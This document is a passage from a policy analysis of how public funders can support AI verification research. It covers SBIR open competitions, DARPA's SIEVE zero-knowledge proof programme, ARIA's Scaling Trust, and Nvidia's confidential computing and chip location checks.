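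A "defence contract" here means any contract above $50,000 from any part of the Department of Defense, and it need not involve the technology in the original proposal. Aevum, which designs drone-launched rockets, won a $50,000 Open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million Air Force launch contract that September. The contract came before a three-month project would normally have finished, so it is hard to attribute to the research itself. Anduril, a defence start-up, also got its first government contract through an Open award in 2019, and by the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in contracts. But it already had venture capital and might well have entered the defence market without the award. Comparing firms that narrowly won awards with firms that narrowly lost gives much better evidence than either example.

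### Firms that keep winning grants

Critics call firms that live on repeated SBIR awards "SBIR mills". The evidence that Conventional awards create them is weak in the main sample but stronger in a larger one. In the larger sample of 14,743 proposals from 2003 to 2016, before Open competitions existed, a Conventional award raised the chance of winning more than one later SBIR award by 5.7 percentage points. In the 2010s, only 20–25% of the Department of Defense's Phase 1 money went to firms that had won nothing from the department in the previous three years.

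This problem would not show up in the additionality ratio A. A firm with no other income does no research without a grant, so A is 1 even if nobody ever uses the results.

Open competitions had not produced repeat winners by 2020, when nearly all applicants were new to the programme, but the competitions were only two years old. Congress has since tried to limit repeat awards directly by requiring agencies, from the 2027 fiscal year, to cap the number of proposals a firm can submit. Crowell & Moring's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026) describes the cap as a compromise over SBIR mills.

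A verification funder should be slower to treat repeat grants as a sign of failure. If a team studies how a state might tamper with chips and nobody will pay for the results, repeated grants may be the only way to keep the team together. The funder would do better to judge the team by whether its designs survive attacks by outside experts than by how many grants it has won.

### Did Open competitions just attract different firms?

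Of the Open applicants, 9.7% had already raised venture capital, compared with 2.3% of the Conventional applicants. Open applicants were also more likely to be in places such as Silicon Valley. If these differences explained the results, the Air Force could have achieved similar results by keeping its narrow specifications and inviting more start-ups. Howell and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways.

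The gap between the effects of Open and Conventional awards narrowed only slightly after adjusting for each firm's age, number of employees and field (using 25 narrow technology groups). It fell from 20 percentage points to 18.6 for defence contracts, and from 12.4 to 10.9 for venture capital.

They then looked only at Conventional competitions, which varied in how specific they were. A tight specification should attract similar proposals, so they used software to measure how much the texts of the proposals in each competition differed. An award's effect on the chance of a patent was 7.4 percentage points higher in the least specific third of competitions than in the rest. For defence contracts the difference was 6.2 percentage points, though the evidence was weaker, and for venture capital there was no clear difference.

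The last test covered 507 firms that had applied to a Conventional competition before 2018 and later applied to an Open one. Because these firms had chosen both programmes, the Open results could not be due to a different type of firm applying. An Open award still raised their chance of a defence contract by 16.4 percentage points. The effect on venture capital was only about 6 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for firm age, size and field.

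The results for contracts and patents hold up well. The venture capital result seems to depend more on who applies, as the researchers suggest. When they split the main sample by age, the gap in venture capital was 22 points among younger firms and close to zero among older ones, whereas the gap in defence contracts was larger among older firms. These subgroup estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that an open call to established makers of data-centre equipment could lead to government sales without attracting new investors.

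### The prospect of a large customer

The researchers' explanation is that the Air Force can't specify a product it doesn't know is possible, and a software firm may not know which military problems its product could solve. An Open award pays the firm to find a military use for its product. A start-up can then show investors that a very large customer is interested.

In *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D*, Belenzon and Cioaca (2025) studied the same incentive in publicly traded companies. They argue that a government R&D contract often carries an unwritten promise that, if the work succeeds, the firm will get the production contract without competing for it. The production contract is usually worth more than the R&D contract. In an earlier version of the study, *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*, Belenzon and Cioaca (2021) reported that the average contractor received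 $93 million a year from production and other non-research contracts and $18 million from R&D contracts.

*The Role of Government Procurement in American Innovation* (Cioaca, 2025) estimates that an extra $10 million in R&D contracts led companies to spend $5.3 million more of their own money on R&D. If companies spent the whole contract on R&D, A would be 1.53. Cioaca gives the example of NASA's lunar lander. When NASA chose only SpaceX to continue development in 2021, Blue Origin offered to contribute up to $2 billion of its own money to stay in the competition. NASA did not respond to the offer, but in 2023 it gave Blue Origin a contract worth up to $3.4 billion for a second lander.

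These findings support the Air Force explanation only in part. Belenzon and Cioaca found that companies added money mainly when they were large and could manufacture the product themselves, and that the extra work led to scientific publications but not to patents. The Air Force winners, by contrast, were small firms and did patent more. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *The Private Value of Innovating for the Government* that an R&D contract's value to a company was linked to later production contracts only when a large or vertically integrated firm won the R&D contract without competition.

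Government demand also can't explain why Open awards did better than Conventional ones, because both came from the same potential customer. If anything, Conventional winners had the advantage, since the Air Force had told them exactly what it wanted. The Department of Energy was not expected to buy what its grantees made, but its grants still attracted venture capital.

| Programme | Private market for the technology | Is the funder a likely buyer? | Effect of a Phase 1 award on venture capital |
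|---|---|---|---|
| Energy grants | Usually large | No | +9 points |
| Air Force, Open | Usually large | Yes | +12 points |
| Air Force, Conventional | Often narrow | Yes | None measurable |

On this comparison, investors care more about a private market than about a government buyer. The comparison is rough because the programmes differ in other ways. Howell and colleagues point out that the energy topics were broader than the Air Force's Conventional topics and that more of the energy winners were new to the programme.

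### What carries over to AI verification

The Air Force results favour adapting commercial technology. A funder could ask companies that already sell network monitors, power meters or secure chips what their products could prove about a data centre's workload, instead of ordering a particular device. *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, a Microeconomic Insights summary for general readers, suggests that open competitions suit technology that is modular, widely used by civilians and sold in markets that new firms can easily enter. Much data-centre equipment fits that description, but the design of leading AI chips does not.

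The advantage of Open awards was also larger outside the defence industry. Across all proposals since 2003, an Open award's effect on the chance of a defence contract was 9.4 points higher than a Conventional award's. Excluding aerospace and defence firms raised the difference to 16.4 points. Industry data covered only about half the sample, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the result is encouraging for AI verification, whose likely suppliers are ordinary technology companies.

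None of the outcomes measured how well a product resists a hostile state. Suppose a firm adapts a power monitor that cloud companies use to find faulty chips, then wins a government contract, raises $10 million and patents the design. Each of these results counts as a success by the Air Force measures. But the monitor is useless for checking the state that owns the building if that state can feed it false readings. Venture capital could make this worse, because investors will want the firm to work on features that cloud companies pay for.

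The same measures would undervalue some verification research. Howell and colleagues treat a later contract as a requirement for success because the military has no other way to put SBIR technology to use, but verification research can be useful without a sale. For example, if a team finds a way to extract the signing key from a widely used chip, inspectors will know not to rely on that chip's attestations.

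A funder can heed the warning against narrow specifications by leaving the product open while still defining the threat strictly. For example, it could ask for any method of proving that a chip's activity log is genuine when the opponent controls the building for a month and can order the chip maker to help. One firm might propose a sealed enclosure, another a tap on the network cables. Under Howell and colleagues' text measure, such a competition would probably count as non-specific because the proposals would vary so much. They did not test competitions designed this way, so this is a reasonable but unproven extension of their results. The funder would also have to change the scoring, since a proposal judged on technology, team and commercial potential could win with weak security.

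### When no agency is yet a buyer

An Air Force grantee could hope to sell to an organisation that already had a budget. In a hypothetical case where no government has yet committed to buying verification equipment, there is a 10% chance that a buyer will appear. A firm must spend $5 million to turn its prototype into a product, and a government order would bring in $50 million before that cost. A grant for a feasibility study would raise the firm's chance of winning the order from 8% to 20%.

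| Situation | Expected income without the grant | Expected income with it | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer exists, no private sales | $4.0 million | $10.0 million | Invests only with the grant |
| No buyer yet, no private sales | $0.4 million | $1.0 million | Never invests |
| No buyer yet, $4.2 million from private sales | $4.6 million | $5.2 million | Invests only with the grant |
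| No buyer yet, $8 million from private sales | $8.4 million | $9.0 million | Invests anyway |

Without a buyer, this grant changes the firm's decision only if private sales would bring in between $4.0 million and $4.6 million. The firm has a rough idea of its likely sales, but the funder does not, and every applicant has a reason to say that it needs the help. Small exploratory awards are therefore likely to achieve less in a field without buyers than they did at the Air Force. If the funder also covered $2 million of the $5 million development cost, the grant would change the decision of any firm expecting between $2.0 million and $4.6 million from private sales.

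Belenzon and Cioaca found that R&D contracts drew in less company money over time, as the US government increasingly separated them from production contracts. Other things changed over the same decades, but the decline is what we would expect if firms were responding to the chance of a later sale. Cioaca also notes that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could not guarantee demand in the way the Army, Navy and Air Force could, because 91% of its contract spending went on R&D and it bought few products. A verification funder is in much the same position, so it would be unwise to budget for an A of 1.5.

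Some rules that work for the military would exclude the most neglected verification work. The Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026) describes a new kind of SBIR award of up to $30 million, which the firm must match dollar for dollar with new private money or other federal funds. At the Department of Defense, a senior acquisition official must also commit to including the technology in the department's budget plans. These conditions are sensible where buyers exist, because they stop the government from paying for a large prototype that nobody wants. A firm adapting a commercial monitor might find private matching funds, but a team building tamper detection for a future treaty would probably find neither matching funds nor an official willing to make that commitment, even if its design were good.

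## ARPA-style programmes in cryptography that blockchain investors also fund

DARPA often pays for research that has neither matching funds nor a promised buyer. It funded work on zero-knowledge proofs this way from 2020 to 2024, through its Securing Information for Encrypted Verification and Evaluation (SIEVE) programme. Blockchain investors put far more money into zero-knowledge proofs over the same years, so DARPA's funding may not have made a difference.

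### How an ARPA-style programme works

The US government created ARPA, now called DARPA, in 1958 and soon assigned it problems such as detecting nuclear tests. An ARPA-style programme has a technical goal, a budget, an end date and a single manager. Managers usually come from universities or companies and stay for three to five years. They choose the teams, set numerical targets for each phase, and can move money from failing projects to promising ones.

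In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) treat this authority to design programmes, choose projects and manage them actively as the core of the ARPA model, along with administrative flexibility. They think the model suits research with a definite mission, on young technologies that could still improve quickly, in fields where existing institutions develop them poorly. Zero-knowledge proofs were young and improving quickly in 2019, but it is less clear that existing institutions were developing them poorly, because investors were already paying for the technology, though mainly for use in blockchains.

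A funder that can cancel projects can limit crowding-out as well as losses from failed projects. Suppose it starts ten projects that each cost $1 million a year for three years, and after the first year companies begin paying for the same work in four of them. Stopping those four saves $8 million, enough for eight new one-year trials. Under ordinary three-year grants, the funder would keep paying for all ten. The programme manager has to follow the companies closely enough to notice when they start funding the work.

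Much of the evidence on ARPA-style funding comes from ARPA-E, the US energy agency modelled on DARPA. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney used the agency's internal records and found that managers favoured proposals on which expert reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer rated the idea highly. A funder that averaged reviewers' scores would reject many of these proposals, so the applicants probably have fewer other sources of funding.

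*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with several other groups. The funded firms patented more than every other group. They also did better as businesses than rejected applicants, but not detectably better than other clean-energy start-ups. With only 25 funded firms, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. ARPA-style programmes are also hard to evaluate because managers are free to choose projects without a ranked list and a cutoff. Evaluators therefore can't compare near-identical applicants on either side of a cutoff, as Howell did for the energy grants.

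### Why blockchain proofs did not suit DARPA

In 2019, cryptocurrencies were the main practical use of zero-knowledge proofs. Thousands of computers may check each transaction on a blockchain, so a proof has to be short and quick to check. It also has to work without the prover exchanging messages with each of those computers.

DARPA's 2019 call for proposals, *Securing Information for Encrypted Verification and Evaluation (SIEVE)*, argued that these advantages burden the prover, because the prover's work generally grows faster than the statement to be proved. Cryptographers measure a statement's size in gates, the elementary logical operations needed to express it. If the work grows as n × log₂ n, where n is the number of gates, a statement with a thousand gates takes about 10 units of work per gate and one with a billion gates takes about 30. The second statement is a million times larger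 but takes about three million times as much work.

DARPA wanted to prove statements that might take billions of gates to express. Its examples included proving that a program has a security flaw without revealing the flaw, and that a developer trained a machine-learning classifier only on permitted data without revealing the data. Real programs also branch and loop in ways that are awkward to write out as gates. When it announced the programme, DARPA (2019) argued that proofs specialised for cryptocurrencies would not necessarily scale to more complex statements.

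| | Typical blockchain proof in 2019 | What DARPA wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks it | Anyone, often thousands of computers | One verifier or a few |
| Size of the statement | Small | Up to billions of gates |
| Length of the proof | Very short | Can grow with the statement |
| Prover's work | Grows faster than the statement | Grows in proportion to it |
| Messages back and forth | None | Allowed |

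Mac'n'Cheese, a method that the research company Galois developed under SIEVE, shows what a designer gains by dropping the blockchain requirements. For each secret value x in the calculation, the prover holds x and a tag M. The verifier holds a key K and a secret number Δ, which the prover never sees. The four are related by:

**M = K + Δx**

To replace x with a false value x′, a prover needs the new tag M + Δ(x′ − x), and so has to guess Δ. To add two values, each side adds the numbers it already holds, without sending anything. Multiplication needs an extra check, but the work per gate stays about the same however large the statement is.

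Anyone who knows Δ can forge tags, so a record of the exchange convinces only the verifier who took part in it. That is acceptable between two states, but under a treaty with 50 members the prover would have to repeat the proof for each of them, or they would all have to trust a shared inspectorate.

DARPA also ruled out statements relevant mainly to cryptocurrency transactions. This rule was a crude additionality test: it kept DARPA's money away from the uses investors cared about most, but it could not exclude methods that might serve both those uses and DARPA's own.

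### Phases, contracts and measured gains

SIEVE ran for four years in three phases. Some teams worked on turning real problems into gates, others on proving the resulting statements efficiently, and a third group on proofs that would withstand quantum computers. A separate government team tested the results of the first two groups.

| Phase | Length | Kinds of problem covered | Target time per gate | Time for a billion gates |
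|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 months | 1 | Under 10 microseconds | 2.8 hours |
| 2 | 18 months | 3 | Under 1 microsecond | 17 minutes |
| 3 | 12 months | 5 | Under 0.1 microseconds | 1 minute 40 seconds |

DARPA awarded all three phases at once, instead of making the later phases separate options as is usual. It kept the work of applying fairly low by inviting abstracts of up to five pages and telling applicants whether it was interested before they wrote a full proposal. It did not require applicants to share the cost.

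Galois won a $12.6 million contract in April 2020. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Galois seeks to advance trusted computing and cryptography technologies using zero-knowledge proofs* reports that it beat 12 other bidders. Stealth Software Technologies won an $8.5 million contract later that month, according to the same publication's *DARPA asks Stealth Software to help advance trusted computing and cryptography* (2020). Both contracts ran to May 2024 and together came to $21.1 million, or about $5.3 million a year. The programme cost more than that because other organisations also took part.

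Within a year, two teams had proved, without revealing how, that software could be attacked. DARPA called these the first demonstrations of their kind. Its *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) describes a proof by the security firm Trail of Bits that a smart lock could be opened through an undisclosed flaw. The firm's statements took up 86 megabytes to 1.1 gigabytes, and a desktop computer verified them in 23 to 256 seconds.

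Galois' *Advancing the State of the Art in Zero Knowledge Proofs* reports how long it took to prove that three programs contained known flaws: OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic; FFmpeg, which processes video; and grit, a small image converter.

| Program | First measurement | March 2024 | Speed-up | Time taken to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 2 days 23 hours (April 2022) | 7 hours 45 minutes | 9 times | 7 months |
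| FFmpeg | 1 hour 47 minutes (April 2021) | 10 minutes 29 seconds | 10 times | 10 months |
| grit | 17 minutes (October 2020) | 1 minute 33 seconds | 11 times | 12 months |

The gains on individual gates were larger. *I Was Told There Would be Blockchain* (Baron 2023), a talk by SIEVE's manager, gives the time for a basic gate as 450 nanoseconds at the start of the programme and 4.5 nanoseconds three years later. The later time is more than 20 times faster than the final target. But the starting time was already faster than the Phase 2 target. Unless DARPA measured the target and the reported times differently, it had set its early targets too easy, and meeting them is little evidence of what the programme achieved.

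Even after these gains, a proof was far slower than running the program. Encrypting one block of data with AES, a standard cipher, took about 480 nanoseconds in ordinary software and 30,000 nanoseconds inside a proof. In another test in Baron's slides, the prover processed about 15,000 processor steps a second, whereas an ordinary computer runs billions.

### How much of this would have happened anyway?

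By their own announcements, Aleo and Matter Labs each raised $200 million in 2022, and StarkWare and Aztec each raised $100 million. All four build blockchain systems around zero-knowledge proofs, and their combined $600 million is 28 times what DARPA's contracts with Galois and Stealth were worth over four years. Much of the money went on products, marketing and salaries unrelated to research, but even if only a tenth paid for better proofs, that would be almost three times the value of the two contracts.

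This money produced rapid progress as well. Succinct's *Introducing SP1* reports that its system cut the time to prove one blockchain task from 2.2 hours to 4.6 minutes, a 29-fold gain. a16z crypto's *Jolt gets a 6× speedup*, from the venture capital firm's research arm, reports a sixfold gain over Jolt's earlier version. These gains are measured from different starting points than Galois's, so they don't show which side advanced faster. But proving times were falling quickly outside SIEVE, and some of Galois's improvement could have come from general progress in the field or from faster computers.

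The effect on the grit benchmark depends almost entirely on how fast proofs would have improved without DARPA:

| Assumed time to halve without DARPA | When the grit proof would take 93 seconds | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | March 2024 | None |
| 18 months | December 2025 | 21 months |
| 24 months | September 2027 | 3.5 years |

The published speed-ups are consistent with every row of the table. The table also assumes that someone would have tried to prove flaws in grit without DARPA, which is doubtful because blockchain companies had little reason to work on that problem.

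SIEVE's teams produced interactive proofs such as Mac'n'Cheese, and tools that turn ordinary programs into statements about their flaws. One of these tools, Galois's Cheesecloth, accepts programs in C, C++ and Rust. Galois also worked with General Electric on proving properties of a hardware design without revealing it, and with the Estonian company Cybernetica on letting drivers prove that they qualify for an electric-car subsidy without handing over their travel history. SRI, another participant, produced proof software whose mathematics a computer had checked. It ran 3,000 times faster than earlier software checked this way and matched the speed of unchecked code.

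Companies such as Succinct concentrated on short proofs that anyone can check. They have since extended these to very large calculations, which DARPA had doubted blockchains would need. The demand came from blockchains that confirm transactions in large batches. According to a16z crypto, a block of transactions on Ethereum, a large blockchain, can take hundreds of millions of processor steps. At the rate in Baron's slides, 100 million steps would take 1.8 hours, although the processors being simulated are different. DARPA's view of the market was reasonable in 2019 but became less accurate while the programme was running. A manager who had to renew each contract after Phase 1 would have had a natural opportunity to reconsider that view.

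SIEVE and blockchain companies borrowed from each other, though mostly in ways that are hard to measure. Galois says in *Project Fromager* that it used standards from the wider zero-knowledge community to connect the different teams' software. Its partners included QEDIT, an Israeli company that has also worked on the cryptocurrency Zcash. Trail of Bits audits blockchain software. SRI released its work as an open-source library. Evidence that blockchain companies adopted SIEVE's interactive methods is harder to find. They had a reason not to, because a proof that convinces only one verifier is of little use on a public blockchain.

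Measured by spending, the additionality ratio A for the two contracts was probably close to 1. Galois and Stealth do much of their work under contract, and without SIEVE they would probably have worked on something else. The effect on the amount of research is less certain. Blockchain companies were bidding for the same cryptographers, so private money may have made SIEVE's researchers more expensive. DARPA's roughly $5 million a year was too small to raise the blockchain companies' hiring costs much.

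For results, a better measure is the chance that the work would still have been missing in 2024 without DARPA. The following are guesses, based on who else had a reason to pay:

| Part of the programme | Who else was paying | Chance it would have been missing |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about software flaws and hardware designs | Almost nobody | 80–90% |
| Interactive proofs for very large statements | Universities and a few companies | 40–60% |
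| General improvements in speed | Blockchain companies | 10–20% |

If each part took a third of the money, about half of SIEVE's results were additional. The middle figure isn't higher because academic researchers had already developed proofs for repetitive calculations in which the computation grows in proportion to the size of the statement. The best way to improve these guesses would be to check what happened to the bidders DARPA rejected, much as Wallsten suggested for SBIR.

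### Proofs about AI models

Both lines of work have produced proofs about AI. *Mystique* (Weng, Yang and colleagues, 2021) used interactive methods to prove the output of an image-recognition network with 101 layers, which is close to what DARPA had in mind when it listed machine learning among its examples. The team included researchers at Northwestern University, which took part in SIEVE.

The better-known recent tools mostly use short proofs. EZKL, an open-source tool for proving what a model computed, builds on Halo2, a proof system from the company behind Zcash. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proved a complete run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. Like Jolt, it uses the sum-check protocol, a technique from theoretical computer science in the early 1990s. Current proofs about AI models therefore draw more on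 blockchain engineering and much older academic theory than on SIEVE.

A verification funder can probably leave general speed improvements to the blockchain companies, but secrecy deserves more attention. Transactions on many blockchains are public anyway, so a system built to compress them may not hide the underlying data, even if its makers call it zero-knowledge. A state proving something about its best model would need its data hidden. It would also need confidence in the software, since a rival could exploit a mistake in the code to pass off a false proof. SRI's computer-checked approach addresses this risk. Companies with money at stake on a blockchain also want correct code, but few have to worry about an opponent with the resources of a state.

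### ARIA's Scaling Trust

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which follows the same model, is now funding a neighbouring field. *Scaling Trust* (2026), its February call for proposals, describes a £49.8 million programme to build tools that let AI agents deal securely with agents they don't trust. For example, two companies' agents might negotiate a contract without leaking either company's secrets. Grants range from £100,000 to £3 million, and teams must release their software under open-source licences. Part of the money is pull funding, with an initial £8 million in prizes for teams that do well in the Arena, where agents will compete and others will try to break them. According to the programme's funding page, ARIA now expects the Arena to open in early 2027, a little later than first planned.

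ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) overlaps only partly with AI verification. Its FAQ states that it is not an AI safety programme, but the call invites work on tamper-resistant sensors and on proving that sensor readings are authentic, both of which a data centre inspector would need. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the first two theory teams, which are studying whether confidentiality can be built into AI itself and whether models can learn to produce checkable proofs along with their answers.

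ARIA's *Scaling Trust* thesis, which sets out the case for the programme, says ARIA's programmes seek capabilities "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". It gives three reasons why ARIA in particular should do this work. The first is that ARIA can bring together experts from fields that rarely meet. The second is that it can run neutral tests, which the agency thinks no AI lab or other for-profit organisation could do. The third is that interactions among many agents get less attention than the behaviour of single agents.

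Recent investments somewhat weaken the last two reasons. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (HedgeCo.Net, 2026) reports that a private company, also called Arena but unconnected with ARIA's, is worth $3.1 billion and earns over $100 million a year from evaluating AI models and agents. A for-profit organisation can therefore run large-scale tests, but it may not be neutral, since its customers may include developers with a stake in the results. *Asymptote Labs raises $5.5M to track and control what AI agents do* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a smaller investment in tools that record and block risky actions by coding agents. That product controls a company's own agents, whereas ARIA is more interested in what happens when agents with opposing interests meet.

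ARIA's definition of success is better evidence about the counterfactual than its three reasons are. By the end of the programme, ARIA wants market demand to be driving improvements in the tools, in a cycle that will probably continue without it. The thesis also credits the cryptocurrency industry and large technology companies with much of the recent progress in the underlying cryptography. If companies will want these tools soon enough to take over their development, they might also have built them eventually without ARIA. In that case, the grant would make the tools available a few years earlier and make them open. Openness may be the larger benefit, because companies competing to sell agent security would have little reason to give their best work away.

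Some of ARIA's rules should help it avoid paying for work that would happen anyway. Reviewers judge whether a proposal differs from technology that others are funding or developing, and applicants must disclose other funding for similar work. According to the FAQ, ARIA would rather fund new work than pay people to open-source what they already have, and for renewals it will consider whether the money could come from ARIA rather than from venture capitalists.

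The people running the programme should have a good idea of what investors would fund. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust* overview, the programme's director co-founded Flashbots, which builds software for Ethereum, and its technical adviser is an investor who led cryptography research at Protocol Labs, another blockchain company. Such backgrounds can also bring ties to applicants, and ARIA requires reviewers to withdraw from decisions where they have a conflict of interest.

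### Match funding as a test of private interest

Neither programme required applicants to contribute their own money. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice states that match funding is not required, and ARIA pays the full cost of its projects. A match requirement can direct public money to projects that would have gone ahead without it. A company that pays half presumably believes in the project, which can look like a safeguard against waste, but a company that believes in it strongly enough would have paid for all of it.

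Suppose a project costs £2 million, and the funder offers either half the cost or all of it. The right-hand columns give A, assuming that a company doesn't put any money it saves into other research:

| What the project is worth to the company | Without a grant | A if the funder pays half | A if the funder pays everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0.2 million | Not done | No project | 1 |
| £1.5 million | Not done | 2 | 1 |
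| £3 million | Done anyway | 0 | 0 |

Requiring match funding doubles the research per pound in the middle row, but it excludes the top row and does not screen out the bottom one. Protections against hostile states mostly belong in the top row, so a funder who wants them should expect to pay the full cost. Commercial adaptation is spread over the other two rows, where a match makes sense, but the funder still needs separate evidence, such as the company's earlier product plans, that the project would not go ahead without public money.

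ARIA counts a voluntary contribution as a strength in a proposal, which may lead it to favour projects that companies already value. When funding protections against hostile states, a verification funder might do better to scrutinise a proposal more closely if it comes with such an offer. If a chip maker volunteers to pay half the cost of a tamper-resistant sensor, it probably expects to sell the sensor, so the funder could offer a smaller share or spend the money on a project that nobody has offered to support.

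## Nvidia's chip security: confidential computing and location checks

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, already pays for two security features that AI verification could use. Confidential computing keeps data secret while a chip is processing it, and location checks estimate where a chip is. Customers want confidential computing, so Nvidia has a reason to develop it without a grant. The commercial case for location checks is weaker. Nvidia introduced its location software in 2025, when Congress was considering a law to require such checks and a philanthropic funder was offering grants to researchers to build them.

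### What confidential computing protects

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on networks, but a computer usually has to decrypt data before it can work on them. Nvidia's H100, a widely used graphics processing unit (GPU, the usual type of AI chip), closes this gap together with a central processor that has similar protections. A customer running a private model on a rented machine goes through roughly these steps:

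1. The central processor sets up a protected virtual machine and encrypts its memory, which keeps out the cloud firm's own software.
2. The GPU blocks the rest of the computer from the memory it will use, and opens an encrypted connection to the virtual machine.
3. The GPU sends an attestation. It signs this report with a private key that Nvidia gave the chip during manufacture, and the report identifies the chip, its built-in software and its security settings.
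4. The customer compares the report with reference values from Nvidia, and checks a similar report from the central processor about the software in the virtual machine.
5. If everything matches, the customer releases the key that decrypts the model. Data then cross between the processor and the GPU only in encrypted form.

The two reports show which software started, but not what it did afterwards. To find out how long a model trained, a verifier would first have to agree with the prover on a program that records this, and then use the attestations to check that the agreed program was running.

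*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a survey led by the security company Irregular and the research organisation RAND, reports that several groups of customers want this protection. AI developers worry that someone will steal a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which are enough to run a copy. Governments and companies in regulated industries want assurance that an AI provider's staff can't read their data, and a few already refuse to buy without it. Confidential computing also lets a developer run its model on a customer's own servers without revealing the weights to the customer.

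As of 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI are working to bring confidential computing to the models they serve on Microsoft's cloud, and Amazon and Anthropic are doing the same on Amazon's. Gekker and colleagues say that the gap between demonstrations and working services is still substantial. Operators have to manage very large numbers of encryption keys, and to find faults and investigate break-ins without looking at the protected data. These problems are expensive to solve, but the companies facing them are among the richest in the world.

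### Important work that others are already doing

Gekker and colleagues set out to rank the work that would most improve AI security. They held five preliminary interviews and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 experts (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) expanded the list and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts rated the effort each would take, and two researchers searched public sources for existing work. For the 68 projects on the final list, they then calculated:

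**Cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))**

Before averaging the importance ratings, they converted the five possible scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a top rating counts ten times as much as the next one down. Some of the results were:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
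| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Methods for auditing AI companies' security | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Tamper-proof hardware for model weights | 35.54 | 0.03 |
| Online library of security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

Confidential computing ranked fourth by importance but had the lowest cost-effectiveness of the 20 projects whose scores the paper lists. The published average and spread of its importance scores are consistent with 11 experts voting, four of whom gave a 5 and seven a 4. If one of the four had given a 4, the project would have ranked tenth, and if one of the seven had given a 5, it would have ranked first. The experts' agreement that the work is important is therefore more reliable than its exact rank.

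The low cost-effectiveness score could mean that the work requires great effort, that many projects already exist, or both, and the published figures don't show which. Either would be a reason for a small funder to be cautious. The true score may be even lower, because the researchers could count only public work, and companies do much of their work on confidential computing in private.

The "+ 1" in the formula is a simple adjustment for the counterfactual. If nine efforts exist, a tenth gets credit for one-tenth of the project's value. But the actual value of a tenth effort depends on what it would change. It would add nothing if Microsoft and Amazon would solve the problem anyway, whereas a grant for an essential component that all nine have left out could be worth far more than a tenth of the project's value. The score is therefore a reason against a general grant for confidential computing,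 but it is little help in judging a grant for a specific missing part.

The survey discloses several conflicts of interest. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI developers and governments, and two of them co-founded the company and own shares in it. Irregular also helped design the interviews and the workshop. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND gave the full disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias. The conflicts bear more on the survey's high score for audits than on its treatment of confidential computing. However, its evidence that leading AI developers consider confidential computing essential includes a paper that Anthropic wrote with Irregular, then called Pattern Labs.

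### What the companies leave undone

Gekker and colleagues suggest several projects that outsiders could take on. The table adds a rough judgement of who else might pay for each and how much a verifier would benefit:

| Project | Who else has a reason to pay | Value to a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| A common attestation format, with tools to check it | Cloud firms that use several makers' chips | High, because inspectors may find several makers' chips in one building |
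| Open reference implementations, for example of key management | Many firms would benefit, but each can wait for another to pay | High, because both sides can examine the code |
| Confidential training and fine-tuning | AI developers, though most current work is on running finished models | High, if an agreement limits training |
| Tests of how much confidential computing slows a chip | Chip makers and cloud firms | Low |

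The first two suit a grant best, because a chip maker gains little from making its rivals' attestations as easy to check as its own. A funder could ask Nvidia and the cloud firms which of these tools they plan to release within two years, then fund only the others.

Vendors' stated threat models leave out some physical attacks by whoever holds the chip. When one state checks another, the state being checked holds the chip, so better attestation tools are of limited use until the chip is also physically protected. For example, if a grant raises the chance that the tools are ready from 60% to 80%, and good physical protection has an independent 10% chance of being ready, the chance of having both rises only from 6% to 8%. For a company reporting to a regulator that trusts it not to attack its own hardware, the same grant raises the chance of a usable check by the full 20 percentage points.

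### How a location check works

The leading method for locating a chip measures how long it takes to answer a message, or ping, from a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a reply arrives after t milliseconds, the signal has gone out and back in that time, so:

**Maximum distance = 200 km × t / 2**

If a chip's reply over fibre arrives after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster than physics allows. Radio signals are faster than signals in fibre, so a cautious verifier would assume a speed of 300 km per millisecond and conclude from a 5-millisecond reply that the chip is within 750 km.

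The verifier also has to know which chip sent the reply. The chip can sign the reply with a private key, much as it signs an attestation, so location checks can build on confidential computing. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports mandatory checks, makes this point in response to the objection that the checks would create new vulnerabilities.

A chip that is switched off or disconnected can't reply to a ping, so pings alone can't show where it is. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore recommends combining pings with physical inspections. It concludes that such a system would generate useful leads at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but that the system's shortcomings have received too little attention.

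### From a proposal to a requirement

The main events were:

- 2024: IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a think-tank report, found that checks based on delay and needing only new software seemed feasible and fairly cheap.
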